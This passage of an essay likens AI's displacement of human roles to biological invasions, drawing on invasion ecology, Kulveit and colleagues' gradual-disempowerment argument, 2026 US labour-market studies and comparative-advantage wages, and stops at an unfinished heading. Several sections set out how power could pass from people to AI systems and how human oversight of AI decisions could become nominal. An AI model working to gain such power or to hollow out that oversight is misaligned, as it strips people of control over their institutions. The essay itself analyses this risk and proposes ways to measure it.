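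AI systems also vary in how much they depend on such preparation. Older software could process a claim only after somebody had reduced it to fixed fields, which made it rather like the fire ant. A current language model can read a rambling letter or an interview transcript, so it may be able to enter an office whose work nobody has standardised, as Argentine ants seem to enter undisturbed land. If that becomes common, the passenger explanation will fit fewer cases.

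### When the owner does the ploughing

Farmers plough fields to sow wheat, but nobody ploughs a field to help fire ants. If wheat replaces the wild flowers in a field, it would be odd to call the wheat a passenger just because the ploughing came first, since the farmer ploughed in order to grow it.

The benefits agency may have acted the same way. Suppose the form cost $2 million to introduce and would have saved only $1 million in wages on its own, but managers expected it to save $6 million once they could automate the decisions. They would not then have introduced it without the prospect of AI, so AI is part of the reason the caseworkers lost their discretion, even though the agency did not own an AI system until two years later.

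This makes the order of events a poor guide to their causes. A technology can cause a reorganisation before it arrives, because people prepare for it, whereas the expectation of ants doesn't lead anyone to plough a field. Better evidence would come from the agency's planning documents, whether the form would have paid for itself without AI, and whether similar agencies with no plans to automate introduced such forms in the same years. Some of those agencies surely would have, since a form also protects claimants from a caseworker's prejudice or bad mood.

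In this mixed case, asking whether AI is the driver or the passenger leaves out the managers, who chose both the form and the AI. This is consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which already rests on managers' incentives. But not everything people lose along the way is an effect of AI, since officials were losing discretion to forms and targets long before machines could read letters.

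### Restricting AI or restoring the role

The right remedy depends on the cause. Shimoji and colleagues write that if an introduced species is a passenger, restoring the habitat may matter more than controlling the species, but that in the mixed case conservationists should do both. King and Tschinkel drew a similar conclusion from their pasture, where killing fire ants did not bring native ants back.

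A ban on AI at the benefits agency would likewise leave the form in place. Caseworkers might get their jobs back, but they would still have to use the same twenty checkboxes, and claimants with unusual circumstances would be no better off. To restore what it took away in 2024, the agency would have to let caseworkers make exceptions again, give them time for interviews and train new caseworkers. If the AI were the driver, a restriction alone could work, as long as enough experienced people were still available.

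In the Florida forest, restoring the habitat also removed most of the fire ants without anyone killing them. A similar recovery is less likely in an agency, because a forest grows back if people leave it alone, while an agency keeps its procedures until somebody pays to change them, just as the graded road kept its fire ants for 27 years. Interviews and exceptions also might not keep AI out if a later system could conduct the interviews and judge the exceptions. The agency would then also need a rule that a person makes the decision.

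King and Tschinkel consider preventing habitat disturbance the most important step against fire ants. For institutions, this would mean examining a reorganisation when managers propose it, whether or not the proposal mentions AI. A regulator who reviewed only AI purchases would not have looked at the benefits agency until 2026, two years after its caseworkers lost the power to make exceptions.

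## Does losing ground lead to disappearance?

An invader can make a native species scarce without making it extinct. *Ecological impacts of invasive alien plants* (2011) pooled 1,041 field studies of 135 kinds of alien plants. On average, resident species were less abundant and less diverse at invaded sites, although plants as a whole grew more there. Of the 24 types of impact tested, 11 showed a statistically significant effect, and effects varied in size and direction even within a single type.

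Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, divide the path from decline to extinction into six thresholds. The last column of the table adds a rough equivalent for a profession.

| Threshold | Native plant | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deaths exceed births and arrivals | More people leave than join |
| 2 | No living plants in one place, but seeds remain in the soil | Nobody does the work in one city, but former members could return |
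| 3 | The seeds there are gone too | Nobody in that city could return without training |
| 4 | No living plants anywhere, but some seeds in the soil | Nobody does the work anywhere, but some people still know how |
| 5 | Extinct in the wild, perhaps surviving in gardens or seed stores | The skill survives only in books and recordings |
| 6 | Completely extinct | The skill is lost |

Downey and Richardson found no native plant whose extinction was entirely due to alien plants, but they found plenty of evidence that alien plants push natives past the earlier thresholds. In a New Zealand study they cite, 24% of the native plant species disappeared from the study area during 26 years of invasion by a climbing plant, *Clematis vitalba*. The area lost 37% of its non-woody native species but none of its tall native trees.

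Counting only complete extinctions misses the loss of local populations. Ricciardi (2004) points out that a species typically has hundreds of genetically distinct populations and can lose many of them without appearing in the extinction statistics. YubaNet's *Invasive alien species pose major global threats to nature* reports that at least 218 invasive species have caused more than 1,200 local extinctions.

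### How often do newcomers cause extinctions?

Ecologists have disagreed widely about this. Gurevitch and Padilla (2004), in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, examined the Red List, an international database of threatened and extinct species. It listed alien species as a cause of fewer than 2% of the 762 extinctions that people had caused over the past few centuries. They wrote that an alien species might finish off a species that was already declining, or might play no part in its extinction.

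Clavero and García-Berthou (2005), in *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions*, replied that the database's searchable list of causes covered only 39 of the 762 species. It gave no cause for any of the 129 extinct birds, even though some of those extinctions are among the best documented. They read the entries one by one and found causes for 170 of 680 extinct animals. Invasive species contributed to 91 of these extinctions and were the only cited cause of 34.

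That is 54% and 20% of the extinctions with known causes, but only 13% and 5% of all 680. The true shares depend on what caused the 510 unexplained animal extinctions. A later assessment for the United Nations' biodiversity panel, IPBES, reached similar figures. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reports that invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only driver in 16%.

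The 2% figure is therefore much too low, but the higher figures don't show that competition causes extinctions, because they also include predators and diseases. Gurevitch and Padilla cite a prediction that alien predators and pathogens are far more likely than alien competitors to eliminate a native species. The brown tree snake, a predator, played a large part in the extinction of native animals on Guam. Zebra mussels compete with North America's native mussels and grow over their shells, but the native mussels were declining long before zebra mussels arrived in the 1980s. As of 2004, zebra mussels had not driven any native mussel species extinct.

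Plants follow the same pattern. Gurevitch and Padilla examined 602 threatened American plants affected by alien species. Only 4% faced alien plants without also facing livestock, other alien plant-eaters or direct habitat damage. In New Zealand, 2,069 introduced plant species now grow wild, but Zimmer (2008) reports only three documented extinctions of native plants. Yet competition is a common way for invaders to do harm. According to IPBES's *Biological invasions on islands*, it accounts for 24% of the ways in which invasive species harm natives, compared with 18% for predation.

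According to Zimmer, the ecologist Dov Sax, who studied the New Zealand plants, explains that a predator can follow its prey everywhere the prey lives, but a competitor usually can't live in some of the places the incumbent does. Gause's *Paramecium caudatum* died out only in the vessel it shared with its competitor. The Lotka-Volterra model likewise predicts exclusion from one place under one set of conditions. Competition would drive the incumbent extinct only if the newcomer won everywhere the incumbent lives.

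Islands offer fewer places to escape to. Roy and colleagues report that 90% of the global extinctions due mainly to invasive species happened on islands. But the 2011 analysis found that alien plants had no larger impacts on islands than on mainlands. A likely reason for the difference is that an island species often has no population elsewhere, so a loss that would be local on a continent means extinction.

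### Extinction debt

Few plants have gone extinct, which may also be because most invasions are recent. A species has an extinction debt when it still survives but conditions are already too poor for it to last.

*Plant invasions and extinction debts* (2013) used field measurements and a model to examine whether native plants could persist across a Californian grassland where European grasses had confined them to patches that the grasses could not use. The invasion reduced the native plants' chances because smaller patches produced fewer seeds, so local populations died out more often, and because the grass between patches made it harder for seeds to reach empty ones. An extinction debt arises when new populations no longer make up for those that die out (Gilbert and Levine 2010, *Transforming Landscapes*).

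Suppose a native plant lives in 500 patches. Each year it disappears from 1% of its patches and colonises half as many new ones, so the number of patches shrinks by 0.5% a year. After 50 years the plant would still have 389 patches, and a botanist might consider it common. It would take about 460 years to fall to 50 patches, but its extinction would have been likely from the start unless conditions changed. The California study likewise found that extinction could take hundreds of years.

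That study calculated an extinction debt but did not observe the extinctions. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* provides field evidence from 147 remnants of European grassland. The number of long-lived specialist plants in each remnant matched the past landscape better than the present one, which suggests that the plants had not yet finished responding to the loss of habitat. Short-lived butterflies showed no such delay over about 40 years. *Multiscale Threats Shape the Occurrence Dynamics of a Threatened Aquatic Salamander* also links extinction debt to long lifespans and long generations.

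A lack of extinctions is not evidence of an extinction debt, because we would also expect it if the natives were safe. To tell the difference, we can check whether the natives are replacing themselves. Downey and Richardson mention three native herbs in American woods that survived as well as usual among an invasive honeysuckle but produced fewer seeds, a problem that counting only adult plants would have missed.

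An extinction debt can also be avoided if someone acts in time. The University of Toronto's *Invading species can extinguish native plants* describes a proposal to create new patches between the existing ones. These patches would be too poor for the invading grasses but would let native plants spread between refuges.

### Red squirrels and grey squirrels

Britain's squirrels show how other species can change the outcome of competition. Grey squirrels from North America compete with native red squirrels for food and tend to replace them. The squirrelpox virus greatly speeds this up, because grey squirrels carry it without symptoms and pass it to red squirrels, which it usually kills.

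The pine marten, a native tree-climbing predator, has reversed the outcome in parts of Scotland. People once killed pine martens in large numbers, but the population is now recovering. Sheehy, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *The enemy of my enemy is my friend*, compared three regions: one that martens had recolonised 8 to 14 years earlier, one where they had only just returned, and a part of the Highlands that had martens but no grey squirrels. The researchers attached 223 boxes of nuts and seeds to trees. Any animal that lifted a lid left hairs on a sticky strip, and the hairs showed whether it was a red squirrel, a grey squirrel or a marten. DNA from the hairs identified individual martens, so the researchers could estimate how heavily martens used each part of the forest.

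Grey squirrels were much less likely to live where martens were most active, while red squirrels were more likely to live there. Culling can't easily explain this. In the region where martens were well established, it removed only about 0.2 grey squirrels per square kilometre a year, and grey squirrels can reach densities above 50.

The forests may have differed in other ways, since nobody assigned martens to them at random. But surveys of the same three species over time point in the same direction. BirdGuides' *Northern Irish Red Squirrel recovery linked to Pine Martens* describes camera surveys in Northern Ireland that found martens in twice as many places in 2020 as in 2015. Over the same period, grey squirrels halved and red squirrels increased by more than a third.

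The martens eat both squirrels, but grey squirrels seem to be easier prey. QUADRAT's *Research shows significance of native predators to naturally restore ecosystem* reports that grey squirrels did not react to signs of a marten. Saving Scotland's Red Squirrels' *Pine martens* (2018) suggests that grey squirrels never adapted to such a predator in North America. The martens help the native squirrel because the invader suffers most of the losses, whereas the shared enemy in Dickie and colleagues' model helped the invader because the native could not replace its losses.

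The red squirrels recovered because martens reduced the number of grey squirrels and enough reds had survived nearby to move back in, not because the reds became better at finding food. If red squirrels had already died out in Britain, the martens might have cleared the woods of grey squirrels without any reds returning. Similarly, Sheppard and colleagues found that plants' resistance recovered after about 200 years, but such a late recovery doesn't help a native species that has already disappeared.

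The loss of a role may be reversible under the same two conditions. A sharp rise in electricity prices could make an AI system more expensive than a human bookkeeper, but firms could switch back only if there were still bookkeepers to hire. This is the difference between the second and third thresholds in the table. Some plants' seeds may survive in the soil for over 400 years, whereas a former bookkeeper might forget the work within ten. A country that automates a profession can still recruit from abroad, but if every country does so at once, there is no outside supply, as with a species that lives on only one island.

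AI could also have a counterpart to squirrelpox: a side effect that harms people but not the AI system. If AI-written stories flooded a magazine, its editors might respond by accepting work only from writers they already know. New human writers would then lose a route into the profession, even if the editors never published an AI-written story.

The red squirrels had help that people might not have. Martens returned largely because people stopped persecuting them and began to protect them, a change the squirrels could not have brought about. People who lost a role but kept their political influence could change the law themselves, but if they lost that influence too, there would be no outside party to restore it.

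### Staying rich while losing influence

Because people can survive losing their roles, displacement could leave all of them alive and even better off. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment. People might keep their wealth through shares, government payments or a basic income but control a shrinking part of the economy. If their combined income tripled while the economy grew thirtyfold, their share of the economy would fall to a tenth of what it was.

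In the 2011 analysis, total plant growth was higher at invaded sites even though the residents declined, so measuring only total growth would have made the invasion look like an improvement. GDP could be misleading in the same way if more and more of it came from AI systems producing things for other AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same idea to culture and government. Their cultural example is the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, though their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In government, people might have less crime, less corruption and better services, but elections could matter less because politicians would rely on AI systems to recommend, write and explain laws.

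Absolute disempowerment also has a political version, in which a state treats its citizens as a nuisance or a threat and governs them through laws they can't understand without AI.

Kulveit and colleagues consider even the relative version an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own goals. Someone who cares mainly about living standards could reasonably disagree. The disagreement matters less if a relative loss tends to turn into an absolute one.

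### The aristocracy objection

Groups have lost power before without becoming poor. European aristocrats lost much of their influence during the industrial revolution, but many stayed comfortable, and most other people eventually became better off. By this argument, people could also prosper alongside more powerful AI systems by trading with them and living off the property they own, as retired people live on savings. Every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, but the law usually protects them.

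The main reply is that the aristocrats lost power to other people. Factory owners and newly enfranchised workers also needed food, housing and clean water, so institutions that served them kept supplying what the aristocrats needed to live. Data centres need electricity and cooling but not farmland, so if power passed to AI systems, nothing guarantees that institutions would keep supplying what humans need.

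The comparison with retirement has a similar weakness. Retired people can live without working because courts and governments enforce their claims to pensions and property. They also vote, and most of the workers who support them expect to retire one day, which gives those workers a reason to protect retirees that AI systems would not have.

Some defenders of the objection add that AI systems may have interests that matter morally, so their gains should count too. If they do, a world of disempowered people might be better overall than it first appears, though the people in it would be no safer.

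The objection is right that losing power doesn't always mean losing welfare, since aristocrats lost power and still lived well. But it gives much less reason to think that people would keep their welfare after losing power to something that doesn't share their needs.

### From relative loss to absolute loss

People who lose out in competition for jobs still have refuges, such as savings, family, public benefits and their own land. These could keep them alive even if wages fell below what a person needs to live on. For a relative loss to become absolute, something would have to reach people in these refuges, as a predator reaches its prey.

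Rising prices for land and energy could do this, as Moravec predicted. Suppose people's wealth grows by 3% a year, while the wealth of AI-run companies and the price of land both grow by 5%. After 50 years, people could buy more than four times as much of anything whose price had not changed, but only 38% as much land. Renters would be in trouble much sooner than people who already owned a home, who might hardly notice.

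Kulveit and colleagues expect entertainment and other products of machine thinking to be abundant even if physical necessities are not. A family might be able to afford all the films and legal advice it wanted but not the heating for its flat. Companies might also stop maintaining the farms, pipes and delivery networks that people depend on if they earned more by serving AI systems.

Governments could prevent most of this by taxing land or AI profits and paying everyone an income, but people would need enough political power to obtain the payments and keep them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would have that power once governments no longer needed them, especially if AI surveillance let governments stop protests before they started.

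Neither high prices nor a loss of political power has to be disastrous on its own. Voters who can't afford land can elect a government that subsidises housing, and a family without a vote can live off its own farm unless the state or someone else takes it. People face absolute disempowerment when they can't afford what they need and have no political means of claiming it.

### What could hide the loss?

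Humans have long lives and long generations, traits associated with extinction debt in other species. A profession with 40,000 members, of whom 1,000 retire each year after 40-year careers, would still have 30,000 members ten years after it stopped recruiting. That would look like a moderate decline, but nobody would be left after another 30 years. Counting new trainees would have revealed the problem in the first year, just as counting seeds did for the herbs among the honeysuckle.

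Families can also hide a loss of income. Young people who can't find work may live with their parents or on an inheritance, so their standard of living may hardly fall until the money runs out.

Political rights might last longer than the conditions that produced them. Kulveit and colleagues write that investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. If rights also take generations to erode, elections could look healthy for decades after a government stopped needing its citizens. But rights could erode much faster, since governments have sometimes revoked them and seized property within a few years.

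Such a delay is only a possibility, and stable incomes and free elections may be signs that people still have influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring that influence more directly, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and by counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. A government's sources of revenue would be informative too. If taxes on wages fell from half of its income to a tenth while benefits stayed the same, citizens would be no poorer, but the government would depend much less on their work.

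## Are AI systems displacing people so far?

A company can use AI without giving it whole tasks, give it whole tasks without cutting jobs, and cut jobs while people still make the decisions. So we need to measure use, tasks, jobs and decisions separately to judge how far displacement had gone by late 2026. Most of the good evidence is about jobs, and most of that comes from the United States.

### How many firms use AI?

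In the Census Bureau's business survey, 25.0% of US establishments now report using AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Most establishments with more than 250 employees expect to be using it six months from now, but growth in AI use has slowed among those with fewer than ten.

The trend is harder to measure than the level because the survey question changed. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the share of firms using AI had grown by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in a year, which implies a rise from just under 6% to just under 10%. At the end of 2025 it was about 18%. But in November 2025 the Census Bureau had switched from asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" to asking whether they used it in any business function. A bakery that uses AI only to write job adverts might have answered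 no to the old question and yes to the new one. So we can't join the two series, and only the later rise, from about 18% to 25%, reflects a consistent question.

Other surveys give much higher figures. TechInformed reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, and that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be right because they measure different things. For example, an economy could have nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 910. If only the large firm adopts AI, and 300 of its employees use it, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 30% of workers use it, and 91% of workers are at a firm that has adopted it.

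In invasion ecology terms, these surveys count introductions of AI and show how widely it has spread. They are weaker evidence that AI has become established, because a firm that reports using it may depend on it or may just be trying out a cheap subscription.

### What do they use it for?

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a Census survey that ran from November 2025 to January 2026 and asked firms for more detail about their AI use. In 23% of firms, individual workers used AI for their own tasks, mainly writing, analysing documents and finding information. Of these firms, 65% used it for three tasks or fewer. If the firms described their use accurately, the overlap between AI use and a typical job was still small, whatever the systems could do.

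*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that just 18% of firms used AI in a business function. Among firms using AI (presumably the base for these figures), 66% said they used it to help people with tasks, and only 2% reported cutting employment.

Employment tended to fall where firms had built AI into their business functions and invested in their operations around it. After the researchers controlled for both, AI use by individual workers was not associated with lower employment. This makes sense, because an employee who asks a chatbot to tidy a letter still has the job of writing letters, while a firm that rebuilds its invoicing around AI may need fewer clerks. But the association doesn't prove that AI caused the cuts, since a firm in trouble might reorganise and shrink at the same time.

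In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares work to a sandwich, in which the core tasks are the shrinking meat and the checking and supervising around them are the growing bun. If Narayanan is right, AI could take over many tasks and leave most people employed, though in different jobs from the ones they trained for.

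### Layoffs and missing hires

Between May 2023 and October 2026, economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs that companies blamed on AI, or about 5,000 a month. In September 2026, US employers laid off 1.6 million people for all reasons.

Companies' stated reasons for job cuts are poor evidence of AI's effect, because they can overstate or understate it. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, but AI's real effect is unlikely to have fallen by 97% in five months. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who argues that companies have used AI as a convenient excuse for downsizing. But the count also leaves out jobs that disappeared because companies didn't replace people who left. Goldman's model, which doesn't rely on announcements,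 estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June.

AI has also created work. Construction employment linked to data centres has been 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022, though Lichtenberg points out that this work ends when the buildings are finished.

Few people in the United States are losing jobs. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November 2026, which Goldman called the lowest level on record. But employers are also hiring slowly, so if AI is displacing anyone, it is probably job seekers who would otherwise have been hired.

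*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this group. The researchers used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, by how many of their tasks a language model could perform or speed up.

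Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. If the most exposed occupations had grown at the same rate, they would have had about 110 young workers for every 100 at the start. They had about 89, which is about 19% fewer.

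Experienced workers provide a second comparison. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. If companies simply needed less software, employment should have fallen among experienced programmers as well as beginners. Across all ages, employment in even the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

Firms hired fewer young workers into these jobs but were not pushing out the ones already there. The share of those workers who left each year fell, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

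Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how often people hand each occupation's tasks over to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and how often they work on them with it. In occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among the youngest workers was roughly 10% weaker. For workers over 50, the difference was less than 1%. Working with the model had no clear relation to young workers' employment, and was associated with slight employment gains for workers over 40.

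The gap has widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Researchers in Europe have found a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, although firms that use AI intensively employed about as many people as expected from a comparison with other firms. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, reports falling employment among career starters in exposed occupations while overall employment holds steady.

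### What else could explain the gap?

US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive credit makes firms hire less. The Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* is one of the critiques that raise this explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested it by controlling for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. The gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Their measure of responsiveness comes from before 2020 and works best for industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

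In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used government employment records instead of one company's payrolls. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker estimates that interest-rate policy might account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

Tucker also found that hiring dropped immediately. The timing fits the AI explanation less well than it might seem, since few firms could have replaced junior staff with a chatbot within weeks of its release. Some may have frozen hiring because they expected to need fewer juniors, or the drop may have had another cause.

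Remote work is one possible explanation for the gap in the payroll data. New employees are harder to train when everyone is at home, and many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Allowing for remote work reduces the gap from 17.9 points to 15.2. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that another team, using online professional profiles and job adverts, found that remote work explained much more.

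Adjusting for education makes the largest difference. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves to about 9 points and is only marginally significant. It is hard to say which figure is better. If the pandemic left recent graduates worse prepared, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of that effect.

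The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others up to mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the boom, which was gone by late 2022. The fading boom can't explain the other 17, which left exposed occupations lower relative to the others than they had been before the pandemic.

Another reason for caution is that the ADP sample consists mostly of larger firms. In the American Community Survey, a national household survey, the gap for the youngest workers between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points and could be zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration. Young people turned away by large firms may also have found similar jobs at small firms outside the sample.

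AI probably explains some of the gap, because interest rates and remote work don't explain why young people lost most where users hand tasks over to AI. But 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole, and no study has isolated AI's share of the gap.

### Where did the missing workers go?

Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. They compared summers because graduates look for work in those months, and their unemployment rate is then nearly two points higher than in the rest of the year. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one added nearly two points to the rate but didn't change the result.

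In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) grouped graduates by subject and measured each subject's exposure to AI from the jobs its graduates used to take, so AI's later spread can't have affected the ranking. They found that graduates in the most exposed subjects were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less. Part of the earnings loss came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

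These findings are compatible. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't counted as unemployed, and the average for all graduates can stay flat while graduates in one subject do badly and those in another do well.

The move into lower-paying sectors may also explain why the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in how base salaries changed between more and less exposed jobs. Someone who gets an exposed job still receives the usual salary, and the loss falls on the person who ends up working elsewhere. The study's data also leave out bonuses and company shares, so it could have missed cuts to those.

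However, there is little evidence of a general shift into worse jobs. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years and is lower than it was in 2017.

People who do lose a job may find it harder to get another. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Goldman's analysis, in which workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest and finding a new job takes about five weeks longer.

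In an invasion, this kind of impact comes early. Like the woodland herbs that survived among the honeysuckle but set fewer seeds, the exposed occupations have kept their older workers but hired fewer young ones. Such a change shows up slowly in total employment. If people work in an occupation for 40 years and each year's intake is 19% smaller than it used to be, the occupation will be only about 5% smaller after ten years.

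### Who makes the decisions?

An AI system is advising a doctor if the doctor reads its suggestion and then chooses a treatment. If the system's choice takes effect unless somebody stops it, the hospital has delegated authority to it. Employment figures are a poor guide to which is happening, because a bank could keep all its loan officers while they approve whatever the system recommends, or dismiss half of them and leave the rest in full control of lending decisions.

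Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, make a similar distinction between using AI and delegating meaningful economic decisions to it. They present figures on investment, adoption, robots and electricity which show that some preconditions for delegation are in place, but they don't claim to have measured delegation itself. That would require comparable records of which tasks firms delegate and how often people override the results, and they write that no such data exist worldwide. We therefore can't say which stage of invasion the handover of decisions has reached, though we can for the adoption of software.

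Even good records of overrides would be ambiguous. Suppose an AI system recommends a decision on 1,000 benefit claims and officials overrule it 20 times, a rate of 2%. The system may have made only 20 errors, all of which the officials caught, in which case they are in charge. But it may have made 100 errors, of which they caught only 20, in which case the system is effectively deciding most claims.

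An agency could tell these apart by having other officials decide a random sample of the claims without seeing the recommendation. It could also include some deliberately wrong recommendations, with a safeguard to stop them from taking effect, and count how many the officials signed. Kulveit and colleagues propose counting the major corporate decisions that AI makes. That count would need a similar check, because a manager's signature doesn't show whether the manager or the AI made the decision.

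The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, suggests that managers may keep employees because they want "someone to share blame with if things go wrong". An employee kept for this reason still has a job and perhaps a salary, but may decide very little.

### What would count as displacement?

Displacement is a lasting loss of people's share of a role because of AI. A few years of weak entry-level hiring don't yet qualify, because firms might still hire the people they passed over. We can check by following those people as they age. Someone who was 23 in late 2022 was 26 or 27 by mid-2026. The employment gap should stay among the youngest workers if firms eventually hire the people they passed over, and move up into the next age group if they never do.

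There are faint signs of the second pattern. In the payroll data, workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed occupations are about 5 points behind those in the least exposed, but this could be due to chance. In a broader sample of firms, the gap is about 7 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. However, some 26-year-olds have just left university, and the figures don't distinguish them from people who have been waiting for years.

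| What to watch | Ordinary change in work | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| The gap among young workers | Stays at entry age, or closes | Moves up as the missing workers get older |
| People who don't get exposed jobs | Find work that pays about as well | Earn less for years |
| Exposed jobs after a recession | Return when customers do | Stay gone while output recovers |
| Planted errors in AI recommendations | Officials catch most of them | Officials sign most of them |

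The next recession could give especially useful evidence of whether AI is displacing people. The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that automation does little damage to employment in good times and much more in slowdowns. Routine jobs, such as those of clerks and machine operators, shrank as a share of employment in four downturns (the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020) and never recovered their earlier share. Like a disturbance in an ecosystem, a recession removes incumbents, and employers then choose whom or what to put in their place. Briggs estimates that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs during the transition to AI. Goldman expects the larger effects to come after 2027.

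Ecological models may also suggest warning signs. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing the risk from AI with indicators derived from theoretical ecology, and gives three examples from models of populations and ecosystems. Indicators of this kind would have an advantage over a count of jobs, because a model can show where a population is heading while its numbers still look healthy.

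The Lotka-Volterra test of whether a competitor can grow when it is rare gives a simple example. For an occupation, growth per head is

(people joining − people leaving) / people in the occupation

We could compare this rate in places where AI does different shares of the same work. The numbers below are invented.

| AI's share of the work | Growth per head if people have a refuge | Growth per head if they have none |
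|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2% a year | −2% a year |
| 50% | −1% a year | −4% a year |
| 80% | +1% a year | −7% a year |

The two futures look the same when AI does a fifth of the work. In the middle column, though, people stop losing work once they have only the work that suits them best, while in the last column each loss makes the next one larger.

This indicator requires a measure of AI's share of the work, which few employers record. Demand for the work also affects growth, so a translation boom could make human translators look safe. A refuge that shows up in this year's figures may disappear when the next AI system is released.

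For AI agents that can recruit other agents, Crawley and Tanaka propose watching the newcomer's growth instead. They want developers to deploy larger groups of agents gradually and test how much more the group can do at each size, to estimate the critical population size before any group exceeds it. These tests would give little warning in an office, where AI spreads through purchases.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a comparison that crudely resembles the growth indicator, grouping US states by how much their residents use Claude relative to the size of the workforce. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in those with the lightest. But states differ in many other ways, and a fall among young workers could reflect a local slump in technology firms. A better test would follow one occupation, such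 as bookkeeping, in many towns for several years, and check whether human employment stops falling where AI already does most of the bookkeeping.

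## Can people keep paid roles if AI does the work better?

Employers may still pay people to do work that AI does better. Susskind (2025), in *What will remain for people to do*, explains why by imagining that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Every hour Messi spent knitting would cost him an hour of a footballer's income. Slower knitters would give up much less, which economists call a comparative advantage, so it makes sense for them to knit and for Messi to buy their jumpers.

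The Lotka-Volterra model doesn't include trade. Gause's two species of *Paramecium* ate the same bacteria, and neither could offer the other anything in return for a share. People can trade with the owners of AI systems, and both sides can gain even if the AI is better at everything. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe an extreme case in which people are to a very advanced AI what ants are to people. The AI might still have a use for people because it can't do everything at once.

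Susskind warns, however, that having something to do is different from earning a living by it.

### What would the job pay?

Suppose a person can answer one customer complaint an hour and an AI system can answer ten. If the computing power to run the system costs $2 an hour and anyone can buy as much as they like, each AI answer costs $0.20. Companies won't pay a person more than that per answer, so the person earns at most $0.20 an hour.

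Now suppose compute is scarce, and an hour of it could earn $50 designing medicines. Using that hour to answer ten complaints means giving up $50, so each answer has to sell for $5. The person can then earn $5 an hour, although the AI is still ten times as fast. In general,

highest wage = price of an hour of compute × (person's hourly output / AI's hourly output)

| AI's answers per hour | Price of an hour of compute | Highest hourly wage | Pay for 2,000 hours |
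|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2 | $0.20 | $400 |
| 10 | $50 | $5 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $50 | $0.50 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $500 | $5 | $10,000 |

If the AI gets ten times better only at answering complaints, the human wage falls from $5 to $0.50, but it stays at $5 if the AI also becomes ten times more valuable in other work.

A compute price of $50 an hour is plausible. The rough estimate of $400 for an agent's eight-hour day at OpenAI works out to that rate, though this was a list price and competition could lower it.

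Trade can therefore keep a role open for people without providing a living wage. Even that role may disappear once we count the cost of employing someone. If a worker saves $5 of compute an hour but a manager spends $6 worth of time explaining the work and correcting mistakes, the worker isn't worth hiring even for free. A minimum wage above $5 an hour would also rule out the job.

### Wages and the price of compute

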